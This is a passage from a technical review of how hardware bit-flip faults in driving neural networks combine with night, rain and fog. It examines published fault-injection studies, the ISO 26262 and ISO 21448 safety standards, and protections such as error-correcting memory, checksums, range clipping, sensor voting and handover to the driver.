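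The steering figures for the other two roads look more reliable. With the same harmless faults, the largest wheel angle was 0.40 radians on the straight road and 1.36 on the winding road, below the thresholds of about 0.59 and 1.77. The rise on the straight road from 0.5% in daylight to 3.8% in rain is therefore probably better evidence than the much larger numbers elsewhere in the table. But nobody ran the harmless faults at night or in rain, when chance variation might be greater.

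### Doubts about lateral acceleration

On the winding road in rain, 39.7% of faults had a critical effect on lateral acceleration but only 2.3% on steering. At a constant speed, a car's lateral acceleration in a steady bend is roughly proportional to its steering angle, so the two shares should be similar. The acceleration threshold is almost the same in rain as at night, when only 3.1% of faults pushed acceleration past it, so the baseline does not explain the mismatch.

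The extreme values are even harder to explain. The highest lateral acceleration, on the winding road at night, was 13.94 m/s². The radius of a bend is the speed squared divided by the lateral acceleration, so at 12 km/h (3.33 m/s) the radius would be 3.33²/13.94 = 0.8 m, far tighter than any car can turn. Either the car must have been going faster than intended, or the simulator recorded a brief jolt. If jolts can cross the threshold, rain may have caused more jolts without making the car steer badly.

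The largest steering wheel angle was 9.42 radians in eight of the nine combinations. That is one and a half turns, so the wheel had probably reached its stop. Hegde and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that steering is highly sensitive to faults.

### Why so few drives ended in another lane

At night on the obstacle road, 702 of 1,000 faults had a critical effect on steering, but Hegde and colleagues report only three lane changes at night. They attribute this to the controller, which keeps correcting the car's path. In one drive, a fault made the lane centre jump after 6.75 seconds, and the steering wheel turned 45 times as far as in the fault-free drive. The car's deviation peaked 2.4 seconds later, and the controller then corrected most of it.

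The low speed must have helped too. The measure records the largest angle in 460 images, so a single bad image is enough to make a fault critical. For illustration, take a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15. If one bad image turns the steering wheel by 1.5 radians, the road wheels turn by 0.1. Until the next image arrives, the car's heading changes by

speed × time between images × road wheel angle / wheelbase.

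At 12 km/h and 20 images a second, the heading changes by 0.006 radians before the next image, and the car drifts 2 cm sideways over the next second if nothing corrects it. At 100 km/h, the heading changes by 0.05 radians and the car drifts 1.4 m. The drift grows with the square of the speed because a faster car turns further before the next image and then travels further in the wrong direction. This simple model ignores tyre slip and the time the steering needs to respond, but it gives a reason why the low number of lane changes cannot be assumed to hold on a motorway. Hegde and colleagues also expect more failures at higher speeds.

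The paper tests one function at 60 km/h, an emergency lane-keeping assistant that steers back when the car comes within 0.5 m of the lane boundary. The simulated car drifted towards the right-hand line at 0.3 m/s. In daylight, two of the high-impact faults kept the assistant from bringing it back. For night and rain, the paper reports only "equivalent trends" and gives no figures.

### Nine lane changes out of how many?

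Hegde and colleagues state that 0.2% to 0.9% of faults caused a critical system failure, which is 2 to 9 failures divided by 1,000 faults. But they tested 1,000 faults on each of three roads, or 3,000 drives per condition. Dividing by 3,000 gives 0.07% in daylight, 0.10% at night and 0.30% in rain. The counts may instead be per road, because the paper describes the two daylight and three night failures as independent of the road and reports "up to nine" for all rainy scenarios. In that case, 1,000 is the right denominator and the totals are 6 failures in daylight, 9 at night and up to 27 in rain.

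Neither percentage applies to faults in general, although the paper's conclusion describes both as shares of all possible faults. The 1,000 faults were the worst of the 7.94 million screened. The team also tested 200 low-impact and 200 harmless faults per road in daylight, and these rarely disturbed the car. But a sample of that size cannot rule out rare exceptions. If one in 10,000 of the remaining faults caused a lane change, nearly 800 faults would do so, and a sample of 400 would almost certainly include none of them.

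The counts are also small. Suppose the totals are 2 in daylight and 9 in rain, from separate random sets of faults. If rain made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur 6.5% of the time. The difference between 2 and 3 could easily be due to chance. These calculations are only a rough guide, because the faults were not a random sample.

### Did every condition get the same faults?

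Hegde and colleagues do not state whether each of the nine combinations had its own list of faults. They repeated the screening for each combination and describe the faults as 1,000 "per scenario", which suggests nine separate lists. But they found the same layers to be the most sensitive in all nine, so the lists may overlap heavily.

When each condition has its own list of faults, the results compare the thousand worst faults at night with the thousand worst by day. A higher share at night could mean that the same faults become more harmful after dark, or that different weights matter at night and those weights are more dangerous. A carmaker would want to know about both, but only a test that uses the same bits in every condition can distinguish them.

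The team could settle this without a new simulation by publishing which faults caused the lane changes. If the same faults were tested in every condition, and the two that caused lane changes in daylight also did so in rain, then seven faults would have caused them only in rain and none only in daylight. A split that one-sided would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the same counts would be much stronger evidence.

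The choice of screening images matters as well. On the straight road in daylight, no screened fault moved the lane centre by more than 4 cm, but during the drives the steering wheel turned by up to 8 radians. According to the controller's formula, a turn that large requires an error of several metres. The faults must therefore have caused far larger errors on some later images than on the three used for screening. The check with low-impact faults suggests that the screening finds most of the dangerous faults in daylight, but the team did not repeat that check in the dark or in rain.

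### A second set of daylight figures

Hegde and colleagues also ran a conventional test in daylight, with 1,692 faults spread at random over the whole network. A random sample like this could give a failure rate for ordinary faults. They report critical steering effects for 0.2% of faults on the straight road, 3.3% on the obstacle road and 55% on the winding road.

In the main results, only 0.5% of the thousand most damaging faults were critical for steering on the same winding road in daylight. Random faults cannot be a hundred times as harmful as the worst ones by the same measure, so either the two tests used different criteria or one of the numbers is wrong. Any error would affect the percentages themselves more than the comparison between conditions, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to quote any of the percentages as a failure rate.

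### The check on a real computer

To test whether the simulation was realistic, Hegde and colleagues ran the network on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, and the controller on a separate real-time machine. The images still came from the simulator. They tested five high-impact and five low-impact faults. The high-impact faults caused two lane changes both on this hardware and in the simulation, while the low-impact faults caused none. With the high-impact faults, the root-mean-square steering angle was 19% larger on the hardware than in the simulation. The hardware processed 10 images a second, compared with 20 in the simulation.

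The agreement is reassuring about processing delays and communication between the computers. It provides little evidence about the effects of conditions, because all the drives took place in daylight. It also doesn't show how realistic the faults are, because software flipped the bits in both set-ups.

A related thesis suggests that single flips may be too mild a test. In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) added random noise to YOLOP's weights in five patterns, from a single weight to rows and clusters that imitate defects in a chip's parallel circuits. Rows and clusters did much more damage than single weights. Detection of lane lines degraded more than detection of objects or the drivable area, so lane keeping is a sensible function to test. The thesis compares five traffic scenes but does not vary light or weather, so it is not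 yet known whether rain worsens the effect of a damaged row of weights, as it seems to do for a single flip.

### Faults in two other driving systems

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues chose faults differently in an earlier study, *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024). They tested two systems in the CARLA simulator. Learning by Cheating is a research system whose network turns a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command into five points for the car to follow, and openpilot is a driver-assistance system.

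They mostly flipped two bits in a single weight, because error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit but can only detect two. Learning by Cheating has 21.3 million weights of 32 bits each, which makes about 10.5 billion possible pairs. (The paper gives 21.1 billion because it counts every pair twice.) To find the dangerous ones, Schmedding and colleagues ranked the weights by

importance = (g × w)²,

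where w is the weight and g is its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. To a first approximation, setting the weight to zero changes the error by g × w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 therefore scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores only 0.0004. They calculated the gradients from recordings of real drives.

A drive was hazardous if the car strayed too far out of its lane or, with openpilot, followed another car too closely. On a bend in cloudy weather, the shares of hazardous drives were:

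| Faulty weight | Learning by Cheating | openpilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Among the 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% |
| Among the 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% |

The 5.9% for random faults is close to the 6.25% (2/32) chance that two randomly chosen bits out of 32 include the top exponent bit. Apparently almost every flip of that bit sent the car off the road, and almost no other random flip did. Every hazard with Learning by Cheating ended in a crash, while at most 0.5% of drives with openpilot ended in a crash, partly because the software often handed control back to the driver.

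### Cloudy and rainy driving

Schmedding and colleagues then compared cloudy with rainy weather for faults in the 500 most important weights of Learning by Cheating. They ranked the weights using recorded drives, independently of the simulated weather, so the faults in both conditions came from the same set of weights. This makes the design clearer than the one in Turin. But they gave the results by weather only in a chart and drew no conclusion about rain in the text. In a separate test of a safeguard, they used the same group of faults and added sunset and wet conditions, but again gave the rates only in a chart.

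The text reports that single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the fraction. If the flipped bits were chosen at random, the chances of hitting the top exponent bit were 1/8, 3/32, 2/32 and zero respectively, which gives the same order. The number format is enough to explain the ranking without any effect from the weather.

In *Reliable Operation of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous Driving Systems*, earlier workshop slides by some of the same researchers, Yang reports that bad weather made Learning by Cheating more vulnerable to double flips and that the car ran more red lights. The slides give no figures and no fault-free results for comparison. A car whose network detects traffic lights less reliably in rain would run more red lights even without a fault, so the observation does not show that rain and faults reinforce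 each other.

### Several kinds of weather, one pooled result

Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, ran the drives needed for a proper comparison. They sent a simulated car along 25 routes in four kinds of weather, 100 missions in all, and flipped random bits at different rates. They had planned to put a detailed simulation of an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, into the control loop, but it was so slow that the experiment could not finish even in more than a week. They therefore flipped bits directly in the network's inputs, weights and intermediate values.

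The error in the steering, throttle and brake commands grew gradually as the rate of flipped bits rose. The share of completed missions and the distance driven changed much more, and differed widely between missions even at low rates. Weather and routes may each explain some of this variation, but Huang and Liu published only pooled results. They could still separate the results by weather, but with 25 missions in each kind of weather, a success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. They could therefore detect only a large effect unless they compared the same route in different weather.

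*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) tested Learning by Cheating in several kinds of weather but reports its results by town and route.

Older tools often treat weather as the fault. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) groups broken sensors with fog and rain as "data faults" because all of them change the sensor's readings. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) altered openpilot's camera images to imitate rain, fog, snow or mud on the lens. This is a reasonable way to test whether a system copes with bad images, but a test that injects rain in place of a hardware fault cannot show what happens when the two occur together.

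### The right bit at the wrong moment

The 2026 study *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* varied the location and timing of faults but not the weather. Its timing results, described earlier, show that a fault does more harm when the car is already in a risky position, but which bits were flipped mattered even more.

The search starts from the 100 most important weights, ranked by the same formula that Schmedding and colleagues used. It flips their bits one at a time, measures on recorded drives how much each flip changes the network's predicted path, and keeps the one with the largest effect. It then repeats this for a second bit. With flips chosen to steer the car right, the car left its lane in all 80 drives and had a side collision in 87.5% of them. Flips chosen to make the car accelerate caused a forward collision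 in 44% of drives.

The study reports that its method found about 30 times as many hazards as the best alternative. Faults in the 50 most important weights, which had caused hazards in 22.7% of Schmedding and colleagues' openpilot drives, did no more harm in the newer study than having no fault. This is probably because its alternatives flipped only sign bits, while its own search could also flip exponent bits. Part of the 30-fold difference therefore comes from which bits were flipped rather than from the quality of the search.

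The study covers four traffic situations, including a bend and another car cutting in, but it pools their results and does not compare different light or weather conditions. Because the faults and their timing were chosen deliberately, its rates show how bad the effects of two flipped bits can be, which is useful for testing safeguards, but not how often a random fault would cause a crash.

| Study | Faults | Conditions | Results by condition |
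|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues | One flipped bit in a weight | Daylight, night, rain | Yes |
| Schmedding and colleagues | One to three flipped bits in a weight | Cloud, rain, sunset, wet conditions | Only in charts |
| Yang | Two flipped bits in a weight | Includes rain | In words only |
| Huang and Liu | Random flips throughout the network | Four kinds of weather | No |
| *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection* | Selected flips in weights | Not varied | No |
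| Munir | Noise in one or many weights | Not varied | No |

### What the experiments agree on

All the closed-loop studies with flipped bits found that the outcome depends heavily on which fault is injected. Most random flips leave the car on course, but a few, mainly in high exponent bits or important weights, can send it off the road within seconds. A comparison between conditions can therefore be misleading if one condition happened to receive a few more of the dangerous flips.

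They also agree that errors in the network's output are a poor measure of danger. In Turin, most of the faults on the obstacle road at night disturbed the steering, but hardly any took the car out of its lane. In Huang and Liu's experiments, the commands changed little, but how far the car got changed a lot. The difference makes sense because a slow car on a short stretch of road has time to recover, while a long mission in traffic offers many chances for a small error to cause a collision.

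The driving situation changes the outcome in every study that compares situations. This result is better established than any effect of the weather because it holds across networks, simulators and kinds of fault.

Only two sources, Hegde and colleagues and Yang, state whether faults are more or less harmful in rain. Both found them more harmful, using different networks and simulators. The Turin data make it likely that this effect is real in simulation, but they don't establish its size. The only evidence on darkness comes from the Turin study, where the effect was very large with another car in the way and small without one. The only evidence on low sun comes from the sunset drives in a chart by Schmedding and colleagues. None of the experiments reports a separate result for hardware faults in fog, and none took place on a real road.

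## What protects a car when bad conditions and hardware faults coincide?

If a bit flips while a car is driving through fog, the car must either keep perceiving the road well enough to drive, or detect that it can't and slow down, stop or hand over to the driver in time. Two standards govern how carmakers demonstrate this. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system that is working as designed.

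### What the standards require

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where this could happen, and how easily a driver or others could still prevent it. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control. For hardware that breaks at random, the 2018 edition gives these targets, which are only recommendations at level B:

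| Level | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Single faults covered | Latent faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 60% |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | 97% | 80% |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 90% |

A single fault counts as covered if it cannot cause the hazard by itself or if a safety mechanism catches it. A latent fault, such as a defect in the circuit that corrects memory errors, goes unnoticed and does no harm until a second fault occurs.

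A perception network cannot meet the limit for level D without protection. By the rough estimate given earlier, unprotected fast memory holding YOLOP's weights would have one bit flip every 820 hours. If 3% of flips were dangerous, there would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous flips per hour. To meet the limit, a safety mechanism could let through only one in 3,700 of them.

ISO 21448 has no comparable table. Carmakers choose a limit themselves, following a principle such as "no more harm than human drivers cause", and derive their test targets from it (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives an example with invented accident figures. If human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, the automated system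 must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour, with an extra margin.

Both standards can miss a fault that is dangerous only in fog. In the earlier example, a fault lowers a pedestrian's detection score just enough that the network misses the pedestrian in fog but not in clear air. Engineers who test hardware faults on clear images may count the fault as harmless, and engineers who test the fault-free network in fog see that it detects the pedestrian. The fault resembles a latent fault, but it becomes dangerous when the weather changes rather than when a second fault occurs, so the latent-fault target doesn't clearly cover it.

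*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* classifies combined faults, such as moisture in a cracked lens, as falling where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 intersect. It notes that ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, which leaves it unclear who must analyse the combination.

Engineers can also weaken the hardware targets by describing a situation too narrowly. A fatal collision that nobody can prevent is level D if the situation is common, but only level B if the situation is rare. Describing the situation as "pedestrian ahead in fog" instead of "pedestrian ahead" could therefore raise the permitted failure rate tenfold. Werling and colleagues avoid this by leaving out conditions that make a failure more likely but don't make its consequences worse.

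### Attempts to analyse both together

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm applied both standards to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They assessed the hazard that the perception software misjudges the road, so the feature switches on where it should not. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but under ISO 21448 they found that it could cause severe injuries and needed further measures.

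The result matters for hardware faults because many parts that support perception, including image processors and neural network accelerators, are rated QM, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. A QM part has no failure-rate target, even if a flipped bit in it could be dangerous on a foggy road. But the analysis traces the hazard to a flaw in the network's training and does not consider a hardware fault occurring in bad weather.

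The framework by Werling and colleagues comes from BMW's development of a system that lets drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The team argues that such a system needs one safety concept for faults and performance limits, because both involve the same software components. But the framework's statistical model covers only performance limits and leaves hardware faults to the methods of ISO 26262. The main worked example assumes that monitors detect extreme weather and component failures, and then hand control to the driver or stop the car. Under this assumption, either one is unlikely to coincide with the hazard, so the example excludes cases where both are present.

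Dai's master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), turned fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, into networks of linked probabilities. Such a network could include both a flipped bit and fog, but the thesis models collisions from component failures in one case study and missed objects in another. In the second, adverse weather was present in 46% of detection failures and a blocked view in 59%, which total more than 100% because both can occur at once. Joining the two models would require the probability of missing an object when a fault and fog coincide, which few experiments have measured.

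### Checks on memory and arithmetic

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, typically 8 for every 64, which makes the memory 12.5% larger. The extra bits ensure that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the stored pattern is closest to the original, so the memory can restore it. If two bits flip, the pattern can lie halfway between two valid ones, so the memory detects the error but can't correct it. If three bits flip, the pattern may be closest to a wrong one, and the memory then changes the data to that wrong pattern without any warning.

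Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aspis* that a program normally stops when the memory detects a double flip, which is not acceptable in a moving car. They also cite field data in which faults affecting several bits were as common as single flips in DDR4, a recent type of main memory. Stronger codes can correct these faults, but with overhead they call prohibitive. Error correction also protects only stored data, not the circuits that multiply and add.

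Duplicating a calculation can protect against faults in the circuits that perform it. Two copies reveal an error when their results differ, and three copies can outvote it. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) reports that the extra resources needed for three copies are more than double those of the original. Duplication misses an error when all the copies read the same corrupted weight or run on the same defective circuit, because they then agree on the same wrong answer.

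*Aspis* saves memory by storing spare copies of only the most important weights. It ranks the weights with a formula based on how the network responds to sample images, the same kind of formula used in the tests of Learning by Cheating. If the samples all show daylight, weights that matter mainly at night may rank too low to be copied.

Checksums can detect calculation errors with less computation than full duplication. Suppose a layer has the weights 1 and 2 for its first output and 3 and 4 for its second, and receives the inputs 5 and 6. The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the two weights for each input gives 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the inputs gives the same total, 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a faulty multiplier turns 39 into 41, the totals no longer match. For a 100 × 100 matrix product, the check needs only about 1% more multiplications. It has to allow for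 rounding differences, so it misses very small errors.

A weight that is corrupted before the computer calculates the sums also goes undetected. If the 3 has become a 7, the outputs add up to 76 and the check also gives 76. Storing the correct sums, 4 and 6, in advance solves this, because the check still gives 56, which does not match the outputs.

These methods compare numbers with other numbers that should match, without any reference to what a normal road looks like, so fog and darkness cannot set off a false alarm. For the same reason, they don't help when an intact network makes an error on a foggy image, and they cannot correct an image that a cracked lens has spoiled.

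### Range limits and the Ranger test

To set range limits, engineers first run the intact network on many ordinary images and record the smallest and largest activation in each protected layer. They then add a check after each of those layers. While the car drives, the check replaces any value outside the recorded range with either the nearest limit or zero. If the largest recorded value is 20 and a weight with a flipped bit produces 10³⁷, the next layer receives 20 or 0.

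In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues measured how well such limits detect faults. They flipped sign and exponent bits in the weights of the classifier ResNet-50. Checking for values outside the limits detected 99.7% of the resulting misclassifications, and 99.7% of the alarms were correct. They had first confirmed that no fault-free test image produced values outside the limits, so the test could not measure how often unfamiliar weather would cause a false alarm.

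Schmedding and colleagues tested a version called Ranger, which uses the nearest limit, on the driving network Learning by Cheating. They examined four faults in different layers:

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

If the correct value is 2 and the limit is 20, clipping a faulty value to the limit still leaves an error of 18. After layers 10 and 30, the network combines the clipped value with many correct ones, so the error can shrink. Layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, where the clipped value goes almost directly into the car's planned path. Each row describes one selected fault, so the percentages are not failure rates for whole layers.

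The team recorded the limits in cloudy weather, with good visibility and no glare, so they can be too low or too high for other conditions. For example, if a channel that responds to headlamps never exceeds 2 under a cloudy sky but normally reaches 4 at night, Ranger would cut it to 2 every night, even without a fault. If a channel that responds to road texture has a limit of 10 but normally reaches only 1 in fog, Ranger would not detect a fault that raises it to 8.

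Schmedding and colleagues also tested Ranger in rain, on wet roads and at sunset, with faults in the 500 most important weights. Ranger reduced the harm on all three road layouts and in all conditions, with significant improvements in cloudy weather, so the limits still work to some extent in other conditions. They give the individual rates only in a chart and do not discuss whether clipping worsens fault-free driving in the rain. Recording the limits in all conditions would reduce false clipping, but it would also widen the range in which a fault can go unclipped.

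Clipping also works less reliably against permanent processor defects. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) injected stuck-at faults into the registers and arithmetic units of a graphics processor running three small image classifiers. Clipping reduced harmful errors in two of them, but Ranger increased harmful errors in the third, ResNet18. The methods also ranked completely differently than in tests that corrupted the network's numbers directly. These results fit Tung and colleagues' earlier finding that about half of the wrong values from simulated processor defects were zeros, which an upper limit cannot catch.

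### Newer protections and the conditions they were tested in

Transformer detectors need limits in more places. They use "attention", which relates each part of the image to other parts, so one wrong number can quickly affect the whole output. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds limits inside the attention blocks and sets values beyond those limits to zero. With DINO-DETR, this reduced the share of images with faulty detections to nearly zero for bit flips in activations and to below about 3% for bit flips in weights. A variant for Lite-DETR cut the share from 4.5% to 0.5% for bit flips in activations.

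Syed and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal but give no figure. They derived the limits from 20% of the training images. One of their three datasets, BDD100K, includes driving at night and in rain, but they don't report results separately for each condition, so good daytime results could hide poor ones at night.

Fault-aware training exposes a network to simulated faults while it learns, much as other training exposes it to fog. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2024) compared it with ReLUMax, a method that records each layer's largest activation during training and later sets anything larger to zero. The simulated faults corrupted whole rows, columns or blocks of activations, because neutron-beam experiments suggest that faults in real chips do the same. An error counted as critical if it changed at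 least 1% of the pixels or made a class of object appear or vanish.

On real street images from the Cityscapes dataset, 23.1% of the faults caused critical errors without protection, 23.0% after fault-aware training and 13.0% with ReLUMax. On synthetic images from a video game, the figures were 19.2%, 14.4% and 5.3%. Fault-aware training reduced critical errors on the synthetic images but made almost no difference on the real ones, so good results on synthetic images are weak evidence for real roads. Iurada and colleagues report that ReLUMax takes no extra time. Cityscapes contains only daytime scenes in fair weather, and they do not split the results for the game images by weather.

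The error-supervising network by Cano-Páez and colleagues is a small second network that leaves the main network unchanged. It takes the main network's scores for all classes and predicts whether a corrupted weight has caused a wrong answer. If a classifier outputs "car" but its score for "bird" is unusually high, the answer may be wrong. The second network adds 0.32% to 1.13% more parameters. Across five classifiers, it was correct in 89.7% to 96.4% of cases, missed 4.6% to 8.6% of the errors and raised a false alarm in 2.6% to 12.0% of the error-free cases.

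These false-alarm rates are too high for a car that acts on every alarm. At 20 images a second, even a 2.6% rate means a false alarm about every two seconds. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights after an alarm and repeating the calculation, which would resolve most cases but add a delay.

The tests used only general photo collections, with no driving scenes or weather. The second network was trained only on images that the intact main network had classified correctly. Its training data therefore included no scores from an intact network misclassifying a foggy image, so it could easily classify the effect of fog as a fault.

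### Comparing successive images

A car's surroundings change little between images taken a twentieth of a second apart, so a sudden jump in the detected lane centre suggests an error. Suppose the shift from one image to the next follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm on a dry road, and the software raises an alarm when the shift reaches 10 cm. A false alarm then occurs about once a day. If rain doubles the standard deviation to 4 cm, one occurs every four seconds. Raising the limit to 20 cm restores the old rate, but then a fault that shifts the lane centre by 15 cm no longer triggers the alarm.

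The check works best for a brief fault that spoils one image. A flipped bit in one of the model's weights can shift the estimated lane centre in every image, so it causes at most one jump, and none if the bit flipped before the drive began.

A frozen camera is easier to detect, even in the dark. Sensor noise makes it practically impossible for two complete night images to match exactly, so an identical image almost certainly means that the stream has stopped.

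To distinguish a computer fault from bad weather, the software can also process a stored test image and compare the output with a stored correct result. Conditions outside the car don't affect this test. For a network that processes 20 images a second, adding one test image a second would increase the work by 5%. The stored images should include night and rain scenes, because a fault may not affect the output for a sunny scene.

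### Comparing sensors

The BMW framework illustrates a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If the three miss the pedestrian with probabilities a, b and c, independently of each other, the car fails to brake with probability

ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

If the individual sensors' rates are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, close to the values in that example, the rate for the whole system is 0.0011%. Testing the whole system for a rate that low would take about 100 times as many encounters as testing each sensor separately.

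Fog and a hardware fault together can undo most of this benefit. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and the lidar 5%, while the radar stays at 0.3% (all invented figures, with the camera at 0.1% and the lidar at 0.2% in clear air). If a fault then disables the radar, both remaining sensors must detect the pedestrian:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors work | 0.0011% missed | 1.1% missed |
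| Radar disabled | 0.3% missed | 24% missed |

A carmaker that tested the disabled radar only in clear air would see a car that still detects 99.7% of pedestrians.

Fog also makes the sensors' failures depend on each other, because it affects both the camera and the lidar. If 1% of encounters are in fog, the car in this example misses 0.012% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates, as if their failures were independent, gives 0.0024%, a fifth of the true figure. ISO 21448 allows lower test targets for combined sensors only if the sensors are independent, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025).

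A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong, or why. If the radar reports a vehicle that the camera does not, the camera may have a fault, fog may be hiding the vehicle, or the radar may have picked up a false echo. Software that expects the camera to miss things in fog will ignore many of these disagreements, including those caused by a fault.

### Slowing down and handing over

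Slowing down helps even when the software cannot distinguish a fault from fog. In the earlier example of a stationary vehicle on a wet road, a car travelling at 80 km/h that recognised the vehicle one second late needed about 3 m more than it had to stop. At 60 km/h, with the same delay, it would stop about 30 m before the vehicle. Werling and colleagues describe a system that responds to heavy rain by slowing the car, prompting the driver to take over or bringing the car to a controlled stop. However, if the rain detector uses the same camera and computer as the perception network, one fault could disable both.

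Handing control to the driver works only if the software detects the problem. In Schmedding and colleagues' tests with openpilot, the system did this in 21.4% of drives with random faults. With faults in the 50 most important weights, it did so in only 18.3% of drives, although these faults caused far more hazards. Openpilot's most common alert appears when the planning software can't find a path that the car could follow, so a wrong path that the car can follow doesn't trigger it. As the faults became more dangerous, this alert fell from 19.8% to 4.0% of drives.

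These drives took place in good visibility. In fog, a driver who takes over must first find the lane and any obstacles, often seeing little more than the camera did.

A simple limiter can restrict how fast and how strongly the software turns the steering wheel, so that an attentive driver can still correct a mistake. It needs no perception, so it would work equally well in sunshine and fog, whether a flipped bit or a reflection caused the error. Werling and colleagues explain that this can prevent extreme steering at level D, the strictest safety level, but leaves the driver to correct slower drifts out of the lane. The limiter is therefore less useful when the driver is not watching the road.

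### Protection that adapts to the image

Some protections save computing time by focusing on the images most at risk. *Aspis* describes a method called FILR, which duplicates selected parts of the network's calculation and repeats the whole calculation for images it classifies as vulnerable. The predictor by Xue and colleagues, which estimates whether faults would affect an image more than average, could also be used to choose which images to repeat. If 10% of images need a second run, the extra work is 10%, compared with 100% for repeating every image. The second run must use freshly loaded weights, or it will repeat the error.

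Running the network twice only on vulnerable images saves less computation if bad weather makes more images vulnerable. The second run may also not finish before the next image arrives. For example, if the network takes 30 ms per image and a new image arrives every 50 ms, two runs take 60 ms. The car must then either skip images when visibility is worst or carry a computer fast enough to process every image twice.

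A predictor trained on Xue and colleagues' measure could also reduce protection on the darkest roads, because the measure counts an image as robust when even the intact network recognises nothing in it.

A simpler trigger could use a light sensor, the wipers or a separate visibility estimate to turn on full duplication at night, in rain and in fog. In the earlier invented example, rain and dry nights made up 20% of driving time but 53% of fault-related failures. Duplicating the calculation only in those conditions would add 20% to the total computing work and could prevent up to about half of these failures.
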